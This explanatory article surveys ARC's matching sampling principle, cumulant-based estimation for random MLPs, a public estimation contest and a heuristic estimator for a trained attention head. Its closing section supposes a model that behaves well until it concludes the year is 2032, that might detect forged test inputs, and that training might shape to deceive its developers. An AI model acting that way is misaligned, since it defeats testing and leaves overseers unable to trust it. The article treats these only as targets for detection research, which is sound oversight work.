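In 2025 ARC proposed a conjecture that a suitable formula can always break even. This is the matching sampling principle. It says that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant times the list of weights, with the following property. Given the explanation and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator takes at most about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and its error satisfies

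$$\big(G - E[f]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is the mean squared error of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the estimator has to match sampling at every budget.

The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it does not allow the estimator to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a crude calculation puts a network's average output at 0, and we then check 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because the 100 checks don't justify changing the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator would need an explanation of why it does so before it could return 1.

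As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator must then give the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, and a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

The argument for the principle is that any departure from a naive estimate must have a cause. ARC's example is a logical circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs, where a naive calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if the circuit depends on only ten of its bits, an estimator that uses this fact can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and assume 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC claims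 only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

An explanation is of no use if nobody can find it. A second version of the principle, called "train and explain", therefore requires an algorithm that tracks training and produces the explanation in about the same time as training takes. ARC considers avoiding a catastrophe well worth doubling the computation used for training.

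### Wide networks with random weights

The best evidence for the principle comes from a May 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues. It covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate linear layers with activation functions and contain neither attention nor normalisation. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, with independent Gaussian weights, over standard Gaussian inputs.

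The method is cumulant propagation up to some order $K$. A linear layer transforms the cumulants exactly. For an activation function, the method uses Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. The function becomes a weighted sum of these polynomials, with coefficients $\alpha_k$ that depend on the mean and variance of its input. When two Gaussian neurons have covariance $C$ and coefficients $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, the covariance of their outputs is

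$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\alpha_k\,\beta_k}{k!}\,C^k.$$

In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the terms shrink quickly and a few are enough. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues find such quantities by expanding powers of the activation function directly. When $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order of cumulants. Without these two changes, the error did not fall as the network got wider.

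With them, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. For $K = 2$, where the method carries means and covariances, the estimate is about as accurate as averaging $n^2$ samples but takes roughly the computation of $n$ runs, ignoring constant factors. For higher orders, Wu and colleagues compress the stored cumulants, which saves another factor of $n$ in time. They prove that the best version reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$.

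The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the methods often take longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that this is because the team made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware.

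Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random network twice as wide, using the estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

### Deeper networks and a contest

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of one output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. The bound therefore grows with the ratio of depth to width. With four layers of width 256, the ratio is 1/64 and, ignoring the constant, third-order cumulants ($K=3$) would be as accurate as about 260,000 samples. With 32 layers of the same width, the ratio is 1/8 and they would be as accurate as only about 500 samples.

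In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better by any method, including sampling. ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" but expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with learned networks. In Phase 1, which raised the depth to 32 layers, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

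The break-even rule applies directly to the figures in one entry, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. On the 32-layer networks, a full covariance calculation had a mean squared error of $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$, against $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for 5,000 plain samples, so it was about as accurate as 700 plain samples. Carrying a covariance at this width takes as much computation as a few hundred runs of the network, so the calculation roughly broke even with plain sampling. But choosing the samples in opposite pairs and adjusting them to have exactly the right covariance cut the sampling error by a factor of 2.8, which put sampling ahead.

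The same entrant tried three more accurate rules for the covariances after a ReLU. All three made the final estimate worse, and the theoretically exact rule did worst. The crude rule's errors had partly cancelled the errors from Gaussian closure, so reducing them increased the total error.

Higher orders helped little at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and that the fourth-order calculation ran out of memory. In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) describes a compressed fourth-order method whose error after 32 layers was 77% lower than the third-order error, but still eight times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs. The survey and its update cover only what contestants chose to publish, and many of the higher-scoring entrants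 published nothing.

The contest also produced a way to combine the two approaches. Let $X$ be the network's output and $Y$ a quantity from an earlier layer, whose average a formula can estimate well. We sample both and report

$$\text{average of } X - \beta\,\big(\text{average of } Y - E[Y]\big).$$

If the samples gave too high a value for $Y$, they probably gave too high a value for $X$ too, and the second term corrects for this. Statisticians call $Y$ a control variate. The best $\beta$ multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. One entry took $Y$ from the sixth layer and gained a factor of 2.39. The formula only has to be accurate for the early layers, where its errors have not yet built up, although any bias in its estimate of $E[Y]$ carries over into the result. The same method could work for a transformer, with the formulas covering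 the first few blocks.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

### What the method would need for a ratio

None of these networks contains a division. The method of Wu and colleagues applies to functions that act on one number at a time. The obvious way to extend it to softmax is to split softmax into such functions, by exponentiating each logit, summing the results, taking the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplying each exponential by that reciprocal.

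The first two steps, exponentiation and summation, are easy. For the exponential of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, every Hermite coefficient equals $e^{\mu + v/2}$. The covariance series then adds up to the exact lognormal formula, because the sum of $C^k/k!$ from $k = 1$ is $e^C - 1$. However, the exponential grows faster than any polynomial, so neither the theorem nor the extension that Wu and colleagues think possible covers it. Summation is linear, and multiplication is also manageable because joint cumulants give the average of a product.

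The reciprocal is the difficult step. Hermite coefficients are averages under a Gaussian, and the average of $1/Z$ under a Gaussian doesn't exist, because a Gaussian always has some probability near zero. The true denominator is always positive, so the problem comes from the approximation. One remedy is to write $Z = E[Z](1 + \delta)$ and use the polynomial

$$\frac{1}{Z} \approx \frac{1}{E[Z]}\big(1 - \delta + \delta^2 - \cdots\big).$$

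Expanding the reciprocal of the softmax denominator around its mean works if the denominator usually stays close to that mean, and fails once a few large logits dominate it. LayerNorm and RMSNorm need a similar expansion for $1/\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the squared length. This expansion should be more reliable in a wide random network, where the length of a vector barely changes between inputs.

Wu and colleagues can stop the series early because different neurons are almost uncorrelated. But in attention, the logits of tokens with similar keys stay highly correlated however wide the network is, so the terms in $C^k$ need not shrink with width. An error guarantee for attention would probably have to rely on the number of tokens as well, and having many tokens helps only when attention is spread out.

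In 2025, ARC listed random transformers as a possible shorter-term project. In June 2026, it still described extending the MLP work to transformers as something it could ask an academic to do.

### An estimator for a trained attention head

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, carried an estimate through a complete trained model with softmax attention. The model reads ten different whole numbers between 1 and 64 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, 32-dimensional vectors, and no MLP or layer normalisation. Wu wanted to estimate its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

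The method represents each random quantity by ten equally likely bins and stores the mean of each bin, which keeps more information than a mean and a variance. To apply a function, it applies the function to the ten means. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, evaluates all 100 pairs, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. The mean network is the same method with a single bin. Using ten bins is quite accurate for one softmax. In the running two-token example, it gives an average weight of 0.773, compared with the exact value of 0.775.

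The calculation begins by fixing the largest number $v$ and the last number in the list, since the model gives its answer at the last position. The logit between the last token and token $i$ is the sum of two entries from tables that Gabriel Wu calculates from the weights. One entry depends on the numbers at these two tokens, and the other depends on the last number and the position of token $i$. This split is exact because the model has no layer normalisation.

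From the tables, the method finds the distribution of the logit for the token that holds the largest number, and the distribution for a randomly chosen other token. Let $X$ be the exponential of the first, and let $Y_1, \ldots, Y_9$ be independent draws of the exponential of the second. The attention weight on the largest number is then approximately

$$\frac{X}{X + Y_1 + \cdots + Y_9}.$$

The same $X$ appears in the numerator and the denominator, so the method accounts for the dependence between them, which the ratio of averages leaves out. To add the nine draws quickly, it combines two draws into a pair, two pairs into a four and two fours into an eight, then adds the ninth draw.

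Next, the method averages over the last number in the list and calculates the 64 output logits. Each logit is the sum of the largest number's contribution through attention, the contribution of the other nine numbers, the direct effect of the last token, and a constant. The method treats these parts as independent of each other, and the attention weights as independent of the values they multiply. A final softmax over the 64 logits, handled in the same way, gives the probability of the correct answer for each $v$. Averaging over $v$ gives the soft accuracy.

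Several of the independence assumptions are false. The ten numbers are all different, so knowing one rules out that value for the others. The attention weights add up to 1, so they can't vary independently. The last number affects every weight and also affects the output directly, but the method ignores this link after averaging over the last number.

Gabriel Wu tested the estimator on 100 versions of the model, each made by adding random noise to every weight, and compared its estimates with averages of 10,000 samples. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so by the break-even rule, sampling needs at most $(0.5/0.025)^2 = 400$ samples to match the estimator. For a model with a soft accuracy of 0.9, the limit is 144. The estimate took about three seconds, and a few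 hundred runs of such a small model should take much less time. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimate, so the binning may cause part of the overestimate.

On the original model, without the noise, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. Guessing 1 would have been off by only 0.0001, so the much smaller error here is little evidence that the method works better on this model. The noisy models are a harder test because their accuracy depends on how often attention goes to the wrong token.

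### Rare failures and trained networks

The case for avoiding sampling is strongest for rare events. Estimating a small probability $p$ from $N$ samples gives a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so matching an estimate with relative error $r$ takes about $1/(r^2 p)$ samples. When $p$ is one in a million, matching even an estimate that is 30% off takes about 11 million samples.

Wu and colleagues tested this on random MLPs of width 256, with a last step that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Their third-order method took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around one in 570,000, its relative error was below 30%, and sampling would need more than six million samples to match that. The method beat all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities almost 100 times smaller.

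These estimates have done less well on trained transformers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments at ARC on language models with one to four layers, given independent random tokens as input. The task was to estimate how often a given token, such as "tree", would be the most likely next token. The probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internals ran the model on samples, split each vector before the final linear layer into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the event and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling is therefore the stronger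 baseline for rare events, and comparing the formulas only with plain sampling makes them look better than they are.

Hilton persists with these estimates because importance sampling requires inputs that trigger the failure. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would have to forge documents convincing enough to fool it, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. An estimator that analyses the weights would not need any such input. It could find three neurons that each check one detail, determine that all three firing together causes the failure, and estimate how often that would happen.

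Critics, including a former ARC researcher, doubt that such methods will ever work on large trained models. They argue that a trained network contains an enormous number of facts, some with no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed it in the training text. An automatic search for explanations has to treat such facts as given, but not the claim that the model behaves well when asked to, because that is what is being tested. Critics also argue that explaining regularities that don't matter for safety could take far more computation than training did.

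ARC answers the first objection by separating the data from the model. It accepts that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help, and is willing to learn such facts from samples. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, possibly by deceiving them, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. So ARC would use samples to fit a description of the inputs, then calculate the model's behaviour under that description. This still requires enough data to describe the inputs well, including the unusual ones that could cause a failure.

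To limit computation, ARC relies on watching the training. Its current method tracks only the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian, but in a trained network, particular higher-order departures can matter much more. ARC suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which of these to track and updating it at every training step. Reading the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, only a record of how the structure arose would help.

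Beating sampling with these estimates is so far a plan. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had not demonstrated the matching sampling principle in realistic transformer settings. In June 2026, ARC said it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".
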